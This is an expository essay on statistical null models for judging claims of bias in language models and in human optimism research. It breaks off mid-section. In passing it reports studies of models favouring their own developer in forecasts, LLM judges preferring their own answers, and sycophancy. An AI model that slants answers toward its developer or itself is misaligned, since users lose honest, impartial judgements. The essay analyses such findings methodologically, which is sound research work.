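# Rational null models: when would an unbiased reasoner look as biased as a language model?

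## What a claim of bias compares the model with

A large language model is a computer program trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next. Researchers test these models for bias much as psychologists test people, by presenting two versions of the same problem and comparing the answers. Such studies have reported that models are overconfident, prejudiced, too ready to agree with the user (sycophancy) and biased toward their own answers. Each of these findings depends on a comparison with an unbiased reasoner, which many of the studies don't describe. A null model specifies what the data would look like if the claimed effect were absent. In a rational null model, the answers come from an agent that reasons correctly from stated information, a stated prior (its belief before it sees the evidence) and a stated rule for turning beliefs into answers. If that agent also scores as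 biased on the test, the same score from a language model is not evidence of bias.

In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) tested the model DeepSeek-R1 for gender bias using 919 patient descriptions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. When they swapped the patient's gender, the model's answer changed in 14.9% of cases. When they left the gender alone and paraphrased one sentence of each description, the answer changed in 14.1% of cases. The two rates were statistically indistinguishable, so the 14.9% rate is not by itself evidence of gender bias.

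An unbiased reasoner would probably score above zero on the gender test. A model that changes some of its answers under any rewording will also change some after a gender swap, even if it has no gender bias. Gender is also sometimes evidence: some diseases are more common in women, and a doctor who never revised a diagnosis on learning the patient's sex would be a worse doctor. The score of 14.9% means little until someone works out what an unbiased reasoner would score.

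### Three senses of "bias"

Statisticians use the word for a property of an estimating method. Hahn and Harris (2014), in *What Does It Mean to be Biased*, a survey of the idea by two psychologists, give the standard definition:

bias(estimator) = E(estimator) − true value

An estimate is statistically biased if its average over many samples differs from the true value. This kind of bias is not a fault, and it sometimes helps. Suppose 0.3 of a population is sick and a researcher examines n = 10 people, of whom k are sick. The sample proportion, k/n, is an unbiased estimate with an average squared error of 0.021. A Bayesian who starts by treating every proportion as equally likely would instead estimate (k + 1)/(n + 2). That estimate is too high by 0.033 on average, but its average squared error is only about 0.016 because it varies less from sample to sample. The biased estimate also has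 the smaller average squared error for most other true proportions, though not for extreme ones.

Psychologists and philosophers more often mean a systematic departure from a norm, the standard of correct judgement, so whether a judgement counts as biased depends heavily on the norm chosen. The philosopher Thomas Kelly defends an account of this type in his book *Bias* and counts truth among the norms. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of the book objects that people who long ago believed that the sun circles the earth were wrong, but they fitted their beliefs to their evidence and nobody would call them biased for it. The reviewer's position is safer for tests of language models, because a forecaster who gives an event a 90% chance has not shown bias when the event fails to happen. Hahn and Harris also require that the error hold on average, hold across a broad range of cases,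 and do some harm, in the first instance to accuracy.

In everyday speech, bias means unfair treatment, a failure to treat relevantly similar cases alike. The reviewer's example of a bad basketball referee separates this sense from the norm-based one. A referee who always penalises the attacker when the defender was at fault, whichever team is attacking, breaks the rules systematically but favours neither team. Conversely, a model that judges a job applicant by an accurate base rate for the applicant's group, meaning how common an outcome or attribute is in that group, might be right on average and still be unfair to the applicant. A study can therefore establish bias in one sense without establishing it in the others.

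### How researchers collect the answers

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution. The same prompt can therefore yield different answers, and a setting called temperature controls how much they vary. Researchers handle this variation by repeated sampling, in which they ask the same question many times and average the answers.

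Some studies ask the model for a rating. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) had seven models pick a numbered option on a 7-point or 11-point scale, ten times for each version of each question. Other studies force a choice between two options or ask the model to state a probability. If the developer exposes the token probabilities, a researcher can read the probabilities of "A" and "B" directly instead of using the written answer. This is more sensitive than counting changed answers, which misses a fall in the probability of "yes" from 95% to 85% because "yes" is still the most likely answer.

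Many studies also use an LLM judge, a language model that scores or compares answers, often those of other models. Sometimes the judge only sorts free text into categories. In research on self-preference, the judge is the model being tested for bias.

### The parts of a claim

A claim of bias has five parts, which one study can illustrate. Kraishan tested whether longer reasoning protects models from six textbook biases, using pairs of managerial scenarios that differed only in a detail that should not matter.

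| Part | Meaning | In Kraishan's study |
|---|---|---|
| Task | What the model must answer, and from what information | Choose an option in a scenario with or without the manipulation |
| Norm | The standard of correct judgement | The manipulation should make no difference |
| Response rule | How a belief becomes an answer | The model names one numbered option |
| Metric | The number computed from the answers | The shift in the average option, as a fraction of the scale |
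| Comparison value | What an unbiased agent would score | Zero |

The metric is s = k(μ_T − μ_C)/(n − 1), where μ_T and μ_C are the average options chosen with and without the manipulation, n is the number of options, and k is +1 or −1 so that positive scores match the human bias. Kraishan analyses both s and its absolute value |s|, and treats |s| = 0 as meaning that the model's answer does not depend on the irrelevant detail.

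Zero is a fair comparison value for s, because random shifts up and down cancel, but it is too low for |s|, where they cannot cancel. If a model ignores the manipulation entirely but its answers on an 11-point scale scatter with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two averages of ten answers each will differ by about half a point on average, which makes |s| about 0.05. Kraishan's averages for the OpenAI, DeepSeek and Qwen models run from 0.24 to 0.30, so scatter of that size would not account for them. In a study with smaller effects, the difference between an unbiased score of 0.05 and zero would matter.

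The response rule is the easiest part to overlook. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) describes a traveller deciding whether to book a flight. If she books, she earns 0.5 if the flight is punctual and loses 1 if it is delayed. If she declines, she loses 0.5 if it is punctual and earns 0.8 if it is delayed. When she puts the chance of delay at 40%, booking is worth −0.1 on average and declining is worth +0.02, so she declines even though she thinks the flight will probably be on time. Someone who took her refusal as a prediction of delay would mistake her for a pessimist. Hullman and her co-authors conclude that a study can find people biased only if it gave them enough information for a rational agent to identify the best answer. Of 39 studies of AI-assisted decisions that claimed to find biased behaviour, 10 met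 that condition.

The same problem affects tests of social bias in language models. In *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) asked models yes/no questions about one person, such as "Should the school hire Mary?", and forced-choice questions, such as "Who should be hired?" with Mary and James as the options. The prompts gave no information that could decide the answer. Their metric runs from −1 to +1, with 0 meaning parity between the groups. On three of five benchmarks, the yes/no questions produced gender gaps that barely exceeded 0.1. On one of those three, a set of stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences, the same ten models scored between 0.51 and 0.82 on the forced-choice questions.

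Marcuzzi and colleagues read the jump as latent prejudice that comparison brings out, but some of it could be arithmetic. An agent that finds one option likelier by 51 to 49, and always names the likelier one, scores 1 in the forced choice. Asked about each option alone, it might say yes to both and score 0. The forced choice is therefore good at detecting a lean but bad at measuring its size. In hiring, though, a tie-break that always favors the same group is unfair however slight the lean behind it.

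Zero is nonetheless the usual comparison value, often because the score is defined that way. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026), a benchmark of social stereotypes, uses a score on which 0 means no directional bias. Yang and colleagues note that in tests that change one detail of a prompt, the standard and often implicit assumption is that any non-zero change in the output is an effect of that detail. Using zero as the comparison value assumes that an unbiased agent's answers contain no noise and that the detail gives it no relevant information.

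### When each comparison value is right

Sometimes the right baseline is zero difference. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) used prompts in which a user asks how likely the AI bubble is to pop and mentions a possible investment in an AI company. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic, its own developer, than when it was OpenAI. Where one user might invest is almost no evidence about the whole market, so the two forecasts should agree. The researchers sampled many answers to each prompt and compared the distributions, which reduces the effect of random variation.

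Chance is the right standard when the task calls for a random answer. Betley and colleagues asked models to break a tie by choosing randomly between two leisure activities for a user. An unbiased agent would pick each activity half the time. GPT, Gemini and some Claude models instead followed preferences they had stated in a separate conversation, even when they had a clock tool they could have used to randomise. Without the request for randomness, there would be no particular reason to expect a 50% split. For example, an LLM judge that prefers its own answer to a rival's 70% of the time may have written the better answer 70% of the time.

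That case calls for a matched control, a comparison case whose only relevant difference is the suspected cause. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) take questions where the judge's own answer was worse, replace it with an equally poor answer from another model, and measure how much of the judge's preference disappears.

When answers vary for reasons unrelated to the factor under study, the model should be compared with a noise null, a null model in which answers change at random or with harmless rewording but not with that factor. The simplest version repeats the identical prompt. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of gender bias in emergency triage, includes a check that ran 500 unchanged patient descriptions through Gemini-3-Flash twice. A stricter version uses a placebo edit, a change to the prompt that preserves its meaning.

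Whether an edit is compared with repeated sampling or with a paraphrase can decide the result. Yang and colleagues reanalysed a study of how gender and writing style affect medical advice. Of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 produced more change than repeated sampling did, but 12 of those 14 produced no more change than a paraphrase did. The paraphrase also has to change about as much text as the edit does. On one of the triage questions, the rate of answer changes rose from 6% to 14% as the share of reworded tokens rose from 5% to 60%, so a heavy paraphrase would hide a real effect of a one-word swap. A paraphrase that accidentally alters the meaning also makes the test too strict, because it makes the null too noisy.

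A rational null is the right comparison when the changed detail is evidence. Suppose the symptoms in 5% of a set of patient descriptions fit two diseases equally well, and the first disease accounts for 60% of such cases in women and 40% in men. A doctor who always names the likelier disease will switch her diagnosis on every one of those descriptions when the gender changes. She will score 5% on the gender test even without noise, and a paraphrase control would not reveal this because paraphrases don't change the gender. If she stated probabilities instead, her answers on those descriptions would change by 20 percentage points.

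Psychologists first made this argument about people. Hahn and Harris report that simulated agents who reason perfectly look optimistic on the standard questionnaires for unrealistic optimism. Researchers have since applied the argument to language models. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) tests a bias correction on a simulated agent that updates its beliefs by the rules of probability, with random error added to the researcher's readings of those beliefs. Across 300 simulated runs, the correction for noise was necessary when the noise was heavy.

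### The inference

Let M be the metric and m the value that a study observes. The usual test asks whether m differs from zero. The question that bears on bias is how large this probability is:

p = P(M ≥ m | the answers come from the unbiased agent)

A small p means that an unbiased agent would rarely score as high as m. The size of the bias is then m minus that agent's average score, not m itself.

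In the MedQA example m is 14.9%, or 137 changed answers out of 919. An agent that never changes its answer would produce none, so a comparison with zero would count any model that changes even one answer as biased. An unbiased agent that changes each answer independently with probability 14.1%, the paraphrase rate, would produce 137 or more changes about one time in four. This calculation is rough because it treats the paraphrase rate as known exactly, when it is an estimate. Yang and colleagues' framework accounts for that uncertainty by resampling the descriptions and recomputing both rates each time.

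For some metrics, no simple formula gives the distribution of M under the null, and the average of that distribution may be well above zero. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of language models as stand-ins for survey respondents, gives the example of similarity scores that let the researcher reorder the dimensions to find the best match, which makes even unrelated patterns look somewhat alike. The paper recommends a permutation null, in which the researcher shuffles the data some 500 times, recomputes the score each time, and sees where the real score falls among the shuffled ones.

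A large p-value does not show that the model is unbiased, because the test may be too weak to find a bias that exists. This is a concern with the 100 patient descriptions in the medical reanalysis. Yang and colleagues checked whether the test could detect an obvious effect by swapping the patient's gender and asking "Is this patient male?". Answers changed 87% of the time on the smaller of two Llama models and 96% on the larger, far more often than under paraphrasing.

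Their method also detected a bias of more realistic size. They asked Qwen3-32B whether short biographies described a professor or a nurse. Changing a biography's gender to female changed the model's answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing it did. However, the token probabilities showed that the gender change lowered the log-odds of "professor" (the logarithm of the probability for divided by the probability against) by about 0.5, far more than rewording could. A shift of that size lowers the probability of "professor" from 50% to 38% in an evenly balanced case, but few of the biographies were close to balanced, so the answers rarely flipped.

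## Unrealistic optimism: how unbiased people came to look biased

Psychologists developed the case for rational null models most fully in a dispute about human optimism. They had long reported that people expect misfortune to happen to others and not themselves, and Daniel Kahneman called optimism "the most significant of the cognitive biases". Most of the evidence came from a single type of test, which can make unbiased people look biased.

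### Weinstein's test

The psychologist Neil Weinstein introduced the test in *Unrealistic optimism about future life events* (1980). He asked 258 college students how their own chances of experiencing 42 life events compared with their classmates'. On average, they rated their chances as above average for good events and below average for bad ones. Later studies mostly used a scale from −3 (much less likely than the average person) to +3 (much more likely), with 0 for no difference.

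One person's answer proves nothing, because a student who gives herself −2 for heart disease may really have a low risk. Weinstein's idea was to test the group. If rᵢ is person i's risk and r̄ is the average risk of all N people, then

(1/N) Σ (rᵢ − r̄) = 0

The people below the average must balance the people above it, so a mean rating below zero for a bad event seems to show that the group as a whole is too optimistic.

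However, the equation describes risks, and the participants give ratings. In *Unrealistic optimism about future life events*, a critique with the same main title as Weinstein's paper, Harris and Hahn (2011) showed that unbiased answers can produce a mean below zero. They identified three purely statistical mechanisms: scale attenuation, minority undersampling and base rate regression.

### Three sources of false optimism

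Scale attenuation arises because a rating scale has end points. Suppose that 5% of people will get a disease and that everyone knows their own fate. The 5% who will get it circle +3. The other 95% have no risk at all, and they circle −1, a cautious way to report a risk below average. The mean rating is

0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × (−1) = −0.80

A researcher would report optimism even though everyone answered truthfully. The risks balance in percentage points, because the affected people are 95 points above the average risk and the others are 5 points below it, and 0.05 × 95 + 0.95 × (−5) = 0. For the ratings to balance too, the affected people would have to circle +19. Statisticians call this problem censoring, because every value beyond the end of the scale is recorded as the end point. Censoring can also distort language models' ratings.

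The size of the effect depends on the response rule. If the 95% circled 0 because 5 points seemed too small a difference to report, the mean would be slightly positive. Some evidence suggests that the scale matters in practice. *Unrealistic comparative optimism* (Harris, de Molière and colleagues, 2017) cites a 1996 experiment by Otten and van der Pligt in which people appeared more optimistic on a scale from −4 to +4 than on one from −100 to +100.

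Minority undersampling happens by chance in small samples. At a base rate of 5%, a sample of 20 people contains, on average, one person who will get the disease. The chance that it contains no such person is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, while the chance that it contains two or more is about 26%. When a sample has no affected people, everyone in it truthfully reports a below-average risk, so the mean is negative even on a scale without end points. Larger samples reduce the problem. Among 100 people, the chance of fewer than five affected people is 44% and the chance of more than five is 38%. On an unlimited scale, these errors would cancel over many studies, because samples with too many affected people are less common but further off on average. Any single study is still more likely to err toward optimism than pessimism.

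Base rate regression comes from mistakes about how common an event is. Someone estimating a 2% risk can guess too low by at most 2 percentage points but too high by up to 98, so random errors push the average guess for a rare event upward. Suppose the true base rate is 5% but everyone believes it is 10%. Each person also knows whether they have a warning sign, such as a family history, that 80% of future patients and 20% of other people have. By Bayes' rule, people with the sign should put their own risk at 31% and people without it at 2.7%.

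If the base rate were 10%, 26% of people would have the sign and the personal estimates would average 10%. At the true rate of 5%, only 23% have it, and the estimates average 9.2%. These people think the average person's risk is 10% but put their own at 9.2% on average, which looks like optimism. They are in fact pessimistic, because their estimates average nearly twice the true risk.

All three mechanisms require people to know something about their own risk. If nobody could distinguish themselves from the average person, everyone would circle 0. The false optimism grows as people know more, which offers a simple explanation for the old finding that people seem more optimistic about events they can control. A non-smoker, for example, knows that her risk of lung cancer is probably below average, because the average includes smokers.

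### The signature of an artefact

If these mechanisms are at work, apparent optimism about a bad event should increase as the event gets rarer. For rare good events, the same arithmetic also pushes the mean rating below zero, but a low rating then looks like pessimism. Above a base rate of 50%, the people who don't experience the event are the minority, so the pattern reverses.

| Event | Own chances if only the artefacts operate | Own chances if people are truly optimistic |
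|---|---|---|
| Rare and bad | Below average | Below average |
| Rare and good | Below average | Above average |
| Common and bad | Above average | Below average |
| Common and good | Above average | Above average |

Researchers can distinguish the two explanations only by asking about rare good events or common bad ones, and they seldom did. The good events Weinstein asked about included owning a home and living past eighty, which are fairly common.

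Kruger and Burrus (2004), in *Egocentrism and focalism in unrealistic optimism (and pessimism)*, had already found people pessimistic about rare good events and common bad ones. They attributed this to egocentrism, meaning that people think about their own chances and forget that the event is just as rare, or as common, for everyone else. The pattern therefore counts against wishful thinking but doesn't distinguish egocentrism from the artefacts. Harris and colleagues add that a rational person can look egocentric. For example, someone who takes precautions against a preventable disease is right to think herself safer than average, because not everyone takes them.

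### Five studies without the artefacts

Harris and colleagues tested for real optimism in five studies. In Study 1, 102 female students at Cardiff University rated 40 events, most of them from Weinstein's list, on a scale from −5 to +5. The researchers added or adapted some good events to make them rarer, such as a starting salary above £40,000. The mean rating was −0.32 for the bad events, the usual sign of optimism, and −0.46 for the good events, which by the same reasoning is a sign of pessimism.

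The students also estimated how many of 100 women in their year would experience each event. Those estimates explained 58% of the variation in mean ratings across events. The perceived controllability of the event explained another 6%, and its desirability explained nothing by itself. The lowest rating, −1.84, was for marrying a film star, which the students considered only slightly undesirable but expected to happen to about one woman in 100. In a small follow-up, 84 students rated their own chances of experiencing seven common bad events as 0.46 points above average.

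In the other four studies, participants received identical information about a risk and estimated it either for themselves or for someone else, instead of giving comparative ratings. The estimates for someone else serve as a matched control.

| Study | Participants analysed | Risk to estimate | Own risk compared with another's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95 students | Getting an infected hospital bed, shown as a grid with 5%, 52% or 95% black squares | No reliable difference |
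| 3 | 389 people in the US, online | At least two sixes in four dice throws; a falling container contaminating a city's water | No reliable difference |
| 4 | 200 people on a London campus | Drawing the one red counter among six at least once in four draws, and so losing £5 | No reliable difference |
| 5 | 189 people on the same campus | The same draw, with clearer ownership of the £5 | Own risk rated higher when money was at stake |

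These results are evidence of no effect, rather than just failures to find one. In Study 2, the data were 6 to 11 times more likely if there was no difference than if people were optimistic. In Studies 4 and 5, the ratios were 9 and 11.

Studies 3 and 4 also included versions in which the outcome had no bad consequences. People gave higher probabilities when the outcome was bad, the opposite of wishful thinking. In Study 4, the average estimate was 45.7% with money at stake and 37.2% without. The true chance of drawing the red counter at least once is 52%, so a researcher who compared only the 45.7% with the true chance would have concluded that people were optimistic. But the control condition shows that people underestimate this kind of chance even when they have no reason to care about the outcome, and that they then underestimate it by more. Study 5 did not reproduce the difference between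 the conditions.

A weakness of Study 4 was that people playing for themselves did not report being more affected by the result than people judging for another player, and many tried to give back the £5 they had won. For Study 5, the researchers put the £5 note in an envelope with a form stating that the money belonged to the participant. Even so, £5 is a small loss, and the hospital beds and the poisoned water were imaginary. Harris and colleagues also accept that people may be biased in what they choose to find out. Their experiments could not detect this bias because every participant received all the relevant information.

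### The defence of optimism

*Taking Stock of Unrealistic Optimism* (Shepperd, Klein and colleagues, 2013), a reply that Weinstein co-wrote, distinguishes four types of optimism. A person can expect better outcomes than those that occur (absolute optimism) or better outcomes than other people's (comparative optimism), and researchers can measure either in individuals or in groups. Shepperd and colleagues argue that the criticisms mainly concern comparative optimism in groups, and are less serious than they seem even there.

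The distinction is sound, and Harris and colleagues accept it. If 100 students each put their chance of failing a course at 5% and 15 of them fail, the group was too optimistic, and no rating scale can explain the gap. But Harris and colleagues note that most research on optimism measures comparative optimism in groups. Absolute tests also have a problem. Noise pushes guesses toward the middle of the probability scale, so people will tend to underestimate common misfortunes whatever they hope for.

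Replication doesn't settle whether the effect is a real bias, because a statistical artefact would replicate just as reliably. Chan and Feldman repeated one of Weinstein's later studies in 2020 and again found people rating their own risks as lower than others', by 0.4 standard deviations, according to the entry for *Why it won't happen to me* in FORRT's online index of replications.

### Good news and bad news

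A second line of research avoids comparative ratings and measures how people change their minds. In a task developed by Tali Sharot and her colleagues, participants estimate their chances of suffering each of 80 misfortunes, learn how common each one is among people like them, and then estimate again. A trial counts as good news if the figure is lower than the participant's first estimate, and as bad news if it is higher. The update is how far the participant's estimate moves toward the figure, and it is typically larger after good news.

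Shah, Harris and colleagues (2016) argue in *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating* that this asymmetry is also an artefact. One problem is how researchers sort trials into good and bad news. Garrett and Sharot (2017), who argue in *Optimistic update bias holds firm* that the bias is real, give an example. A woman believes that 40% of people like her will be robbed, but puts her own chance at 10%. She then learns that the true figure is 30%. The researcher counts the trial as bad news because 30% is higher than 10%, although she has just learned that robbery is rarer than she thought.

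Bayes' rule gives the rational response:

own odds = likelihood ratio × base-rate odds

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly her personal evidence points toward the event. Her two estimates imply a ratio of 1/6, so on learning that the base rate is 30% she should lower her own estimate from 10% to 6.7%. The researcher would record this correct update as a move in the wrong direction and could mistake it for a refusal to accept bad news.

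Sorting the trials correctly doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose the true base rate is 30%. A Bayesian agent who had guessed 40% gets good news, and one who had guessed 20% gets bad news. Both guesses were wrong by 10 points.

| Likelihood ratio | Update after good news | Update after bad news |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (own risk below average) | 7.4 points | 6.5 points |
| 1 (own risk average) | 10 points | 10 points |
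| 2 (own risk above average) | 11.0 points | 12.8 points |

Agents who correctly believe they are safer than average change their estimates more after good news, even when they are not optimistic. Shah and colleagues simulated 52 such agents at a base rate of 30%. According to Garrett and Sharot, 93% of them had likelihood ratios below 1, and as a group they appeared optimistic. Shah and colleagues then ran five experiments with people, compared the answers with the Bayesian standard, and found no evidence of optimistic updating. They concede that no robust test of optimistic updating exists and that each of their analyses has important weaknesses, so these negative results are not conclusive either.

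### The reply, and a model comparison

Garrett and Sharot answer the sorting objection with data from two earlier studies, in which participants had also estimated the base rate for people like them. Re-sorting the trials by those estimates changed the category of only a few, and participants still revised their estimates of their own risk more after good news than after bad.

Garrett and Sharot argue that the simulated agents do not resemble real people. The agents' average likelihood ratio was 0.70. Among 32 people from one of the earlier studies it was 1.12, not reliably different from 1, and in another research group's data it was 1.55. At the human ratios, a rational agent would show no asymmetry or the opposite one. An average can hide a mixture of high and low ratios, but Garrett and Sharot also compared the participants' updates with what Bayes' rule implied for their own stated beliefs.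 People departed further from the rule after bad news than after good news, so they showed a bias even relative to a rational null model.

Shah and colleagues had also reported that people were pessimistic when they updated beliefs about good events, which is hard to reconcile with a general optimism. Garrett and Sharot challenge this result with a null model in which simulated participants answer at random. Each participant picks a first estimate between 0 and 100, sees the base rate, and then picks a second estimate between those two numbers. When the base rate is 20%, first estimates above it average 60, which is 40 points away, and those below it average 10, which is only 10 points away. The second estimate falls halfway to the base rate on average, so the average updates are 20 points downward and 5 points upward.

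Garrett and Sharot ran 1,000 simulated experiments with each of Shah and colleagues' lists of base rates, most of which were below 50%. Every one showed false optimism about bad events and false pessimism about good ones, the same reversal that Shah and colleagues had found in people. When the base rates were centred on 50%, 5% of the simulated experiments showed a significant difference, the rate expected by chance. To obtain real base rates for a new study, Garrett and Sharot surveyed 227 people about everyday events in the past month. A separate group then updated optimistically about both good and bad events.

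The older evidence for optimism is also open to question after the simulation, because skewed base rates create false optimism about bad events. Garrett and Sharot say earlier studies either had equally large errors for good and bad news or adjusted for any difference.

Kuzmanovic and Rigoux (2017), in *Valence-Dependent Belief Updating*, took both precautions in one experiment. Their 27 participants estimated the base rate of each of 80 misfortunes and their own risk of it. The researchers secretly made up the "true" base rates so that they could control the number and size of the errors in each direction. Participants moved 1.1 percentage points further after good news than after bad. Bayesian agents with the same stated beliefs would have moved 0.9 points further after bad news, so the bias looks larger when compared with the rational null than with zero.

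The researchers then fitted several models to the answers, with a penalty for complexity. A Bayesian model with a bias toward good news beat the purely rational one, and it was the best of the four Bayesian versions for an estimated 88% of participants. A simpler learning model did better still:

update = learning rate × error × (1 − distance)

The error is the gap between the participant's guess at the base rate and the figure shown. The distance, from 0 to 1, measures how different from average the participant feels. The learning rate was 0.81 after good news and 0.69 after bad news.

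This is the best evidence for optimistic updating, but other explanations are possible. All 80 events were bad, so good news always meant a lower number, and a general tendency to revise downward would look the same as optimism. About 60% of the participants also said that some of the base rates seemed odd, and it is reasonable to give less weight to a figure one doubts. Kuzmanovic and Rigoux reply that they assigned events to good and bad news at random, so differences in certainty should cancel out. Random assignment balances the events, but it can't ensure that an inflated risk is as believable as a deflated one.

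### Where the dispute stands

People have no motive to see neutral events as more or less likely, so such events can help separate the effect of desire from the effect of an update's direction. *Optimism where there is none* (Burton, Harris and colleagues, 2022) reported asymmetric updating for neutral events. Garrett and Sharot (2023) reanalysed the data, ran a new experiment with neutral events, and found no asymmetry in either dataset. FORRT lists this as a failed replication of *Optimism where there is none* and records no other attempt. Both papers come from parties to the original dispute, so a test by an outside group would carry more weight.

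*A descriptive Bayesian account of optimism in belief revision* suggests that the average may combine several kinds of people. It finds that most people revise their beliefs less than Bayes' rule requires, that pessimism is more common than optimism, and that a sizeable fraction of people are largely rational. Whether healthy people are biased also matters for depression, where researchers ask whether depressed people are pessimistic or merely lack a bias that healthy people have. Dolan (2026), in *Depression is linked to a genuine pessimistic bias*, reports on a recent study that found evidence that depressed people are truly pessimistic about future good events.

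The case against Weinstein's test is the stronger part of the critique. Unbiased people would produce a mean rating below zero for a rare misfortune, and in Study 1 the desirability of an event had no detectable effect once its perceived frequency was taken into account. Whether people update their beliefs optimistically is still an open question. In two data sets, they still appeared optimistic when compared with a Bayesian agent, but that agent takes every base rate it sees as true. A fairer null would also need to account for how far each participant believed the figures.

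## Ratings that cannot go past the end of the scale

In Weinstein's test, truthful people can look optimistic partly because nobody can report a risk above +3. The scales used to test language models also have end points. Models state probabilities between 0% and 100%, and LLM judges often score answers from 1 to 5. A ceiling effect occurs when many answers fall at or near the top of a scale, and a floor effect occurs when many fall near the bottom. Both can make an unbiased model look biased, because they push random errors in one direction and hide real changes in some groups more than in others.

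### Errors that can only go one way

Suppose the correct answer to a question is 98%, and a model's answers would scatter around it with a standard deviation of 5 points if the scale had no end. About 34% of those answers would be above 100%, and the model can only report them as 100%. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the average recorded answer is

μ − σ[φ(a) − a(1 − Φ(a))], with a = (U − μ)/σ

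Here μ is the correct answer, σ is the standard deviation of the errors, U is the top of the scale, and φ and Φ are the standard normal density and cumulative distribution. In the example, a is 0.4 and the average is about 96.8%. The model looks 1.2 points too cautious, although its errors were unbiased before they were capped at the top of the scale.

Clipping lowers the average more when the correct answer is closer to 100%. The average answer would be 98.0% if the correct answer were 100%, and 89.96% if it were 90%. Noisy answers can drift toward the middle of a scale for other reasons, but clipping matters only within about two standard deviations of an end point. When the correct answer is 98%, clipping leaves the median at 98%, because it changes only answers above the median.

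### The "Bayesian hypocrisy" study

Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet a problem whose computed answer was almost always 100%. A man and a woman work at a hospital, and one is a doctor and the other a nurse. The model estimates the chance that the man is the doctor, learns that one of the two recently performed surgery, and estimates again. It also estimates what share of doctors and what share of nurses perform surgery. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the person who performed surgery is the doctor:

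posterior = pd / (pd + (1 − p)n)

where p is the first estimate for that person, d is the share of doctors who perform surgery and n is the share of nurses who do. In 99–100% of trials the models put n at 0%, which makes the posterior 100% whatever p is. Their own second estimates were often lower. Vitali and Banaji infer that the models failed to take proper account of their previous answers.

The direction of the shortfall is no evidence for this, because no answer can exceed 100%. The shortfall's statistical significance is only weak evidence. Vitali and Banaji compared the reported and computed figures with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which in its usual form ignores exact matches. If every mismatch has the same sign, six are enough for p < 0.05, however many answers match exactly.

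The computed posterior, against which the model's second estimate is judged, may also be too high if the model answers that 0% of nurses perform surgery but would say 1% if pressed. For example, Claude's median first estimate is 67% that the man is the doctor. If 30% of doctors perform surgery, changing the share of nurses from 0% to 1% lowers the computed posterior from 100% to 98% when the man performed the surgery, and to 94% when the woman did.

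A ceiling can't explain all of the results, though. In half the sessions Claude estimated the shares of doctors and nurses first, and all 210 of its posteriors were exactly 100%. In the other half it gave the posterior before the shares, and the median was 95%. Random errors around 100% would have left the median at 100%. But Claude can't have been neglecting an earlier answer in those sessions, because it had not yet given any figure for nurses. The result looks more like an effect of question order, with Claude more strictly applying the rule that nurses never perform surgery once it had stated that rule.

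The "hypocrisy" comes from a second task, in which the models rated a fictional Person X who says that a man is more likely than a woman to be a doctor after learning that both have performed surgery. On scales from 1 to 7, GPT-4o's median ratings for fairness, justness, accuracy and intelligence were all 2, and Claude's were all 1. The lower limit of the scale did not cause these low ratings, because random errors at the bottom of a scale raise the average.

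The models' estimate for nurses raises a different problem. If no nurse performs surgery, both people are almost certainly doctors and Person X is wrong, so a Bayesian agent with the models' stated beliefs would also call the statement inaccurate. The charge of hypocrisy fits the human participants better, since many of them thought some nurses perform surgery. But an inaccurate statement isn't necessarily unfair, and Claude gave the lowest possible fairness rating every time. Both models also rated Person X harshly for making the same kind of claim about a man and a woman who had each carved a pig, which many people besides butchers do.

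### How a ceiling creates a false interaction

Auditors often test whether a change affects one group more than another. The usual method is difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in one group from the change in the other. Suppose an auditor makes every essay in two groups exactly 1 point better to test whether an LLM judge rewards the improvement equally in both.

| Essays | True quality before and after | Recorded score before and after | Recorded gain |
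|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 3.0, then 4.0 | 3.0, then 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Group B | 4.8, then 5.8 | 4.8, then 5.0 | 0.2 |

The difference-in-differences is 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.8, so the judge appears to undervalue improvements by group B, even though it has scored every essay as accurately as a 5-point scale permits. Random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 would change the figure only to about −0.7. A larger sample would make the auditor more confident in this wrong conclusion.

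Giving a judge better information can make the problem worse. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) audited LLM judges that rated answers on a 5-point scale. Correct answers scored 3.91 on average and incorrect ones 2.32. When the judges were given the right answer, the averages moved to 4.90 and 1.60. The judges separated correct answers from incorrect ones far better, but any later manipulation could raise a correct answer's score by only 0.10 points on average, compared with 3.40 for an incorrect one.

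A false interaction can appear even without clipping. Suppose a hint raises a model's accuracy from 50% to 73% on hard questions and from 88% to 95% on easy ones. The gains are 23 and 7 percentage points, but in log-odds both are about 1. The psychologist Geoffrey Loftus made the general point in *On Interpretation of Interactions* (1978). If you can remove an interaction by stretching or squeezing the scale while keeping all scores in order, the interaction may come from the scale rather than from what it measures. No such change can remove an interaction in which the groups swap places or move in opposite directions.

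Economists face the same difficulty with survey answers. Yamauchi (2020), in *Difference-in-Differences for Ordinal Outcomes*, points out that the difference between two ordinal answers, such as "agree" and "strongly agree", is not well defined, although the standard method depends on subtracting them. He proposes an alternative, as do Hole and Ratcliffe (2025), in *Difference-in-differences with ordinal data*. Lee and Lee (2025), in *Difference in Differences, Ratio in Ratios, and Ratio in Odds Ratios*, review the wider problem of outcomes with a limited range and recommend replacing subtraction with models suited to the type of outcome.

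### A judge that rarely gives 0

How a judge uses the bottom of a scale can reverse the sign of a result. *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight chatbots encourage users to become emotionally attached to them. A language model played users who grew steadily more attached or dependent, and in control conversations it played the same users without the escalation. Two LLM judges, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2, scored every reply on seven signals, each from 0 (maintains a boundary) through 1 (neutral) to 3 (actively encourages).

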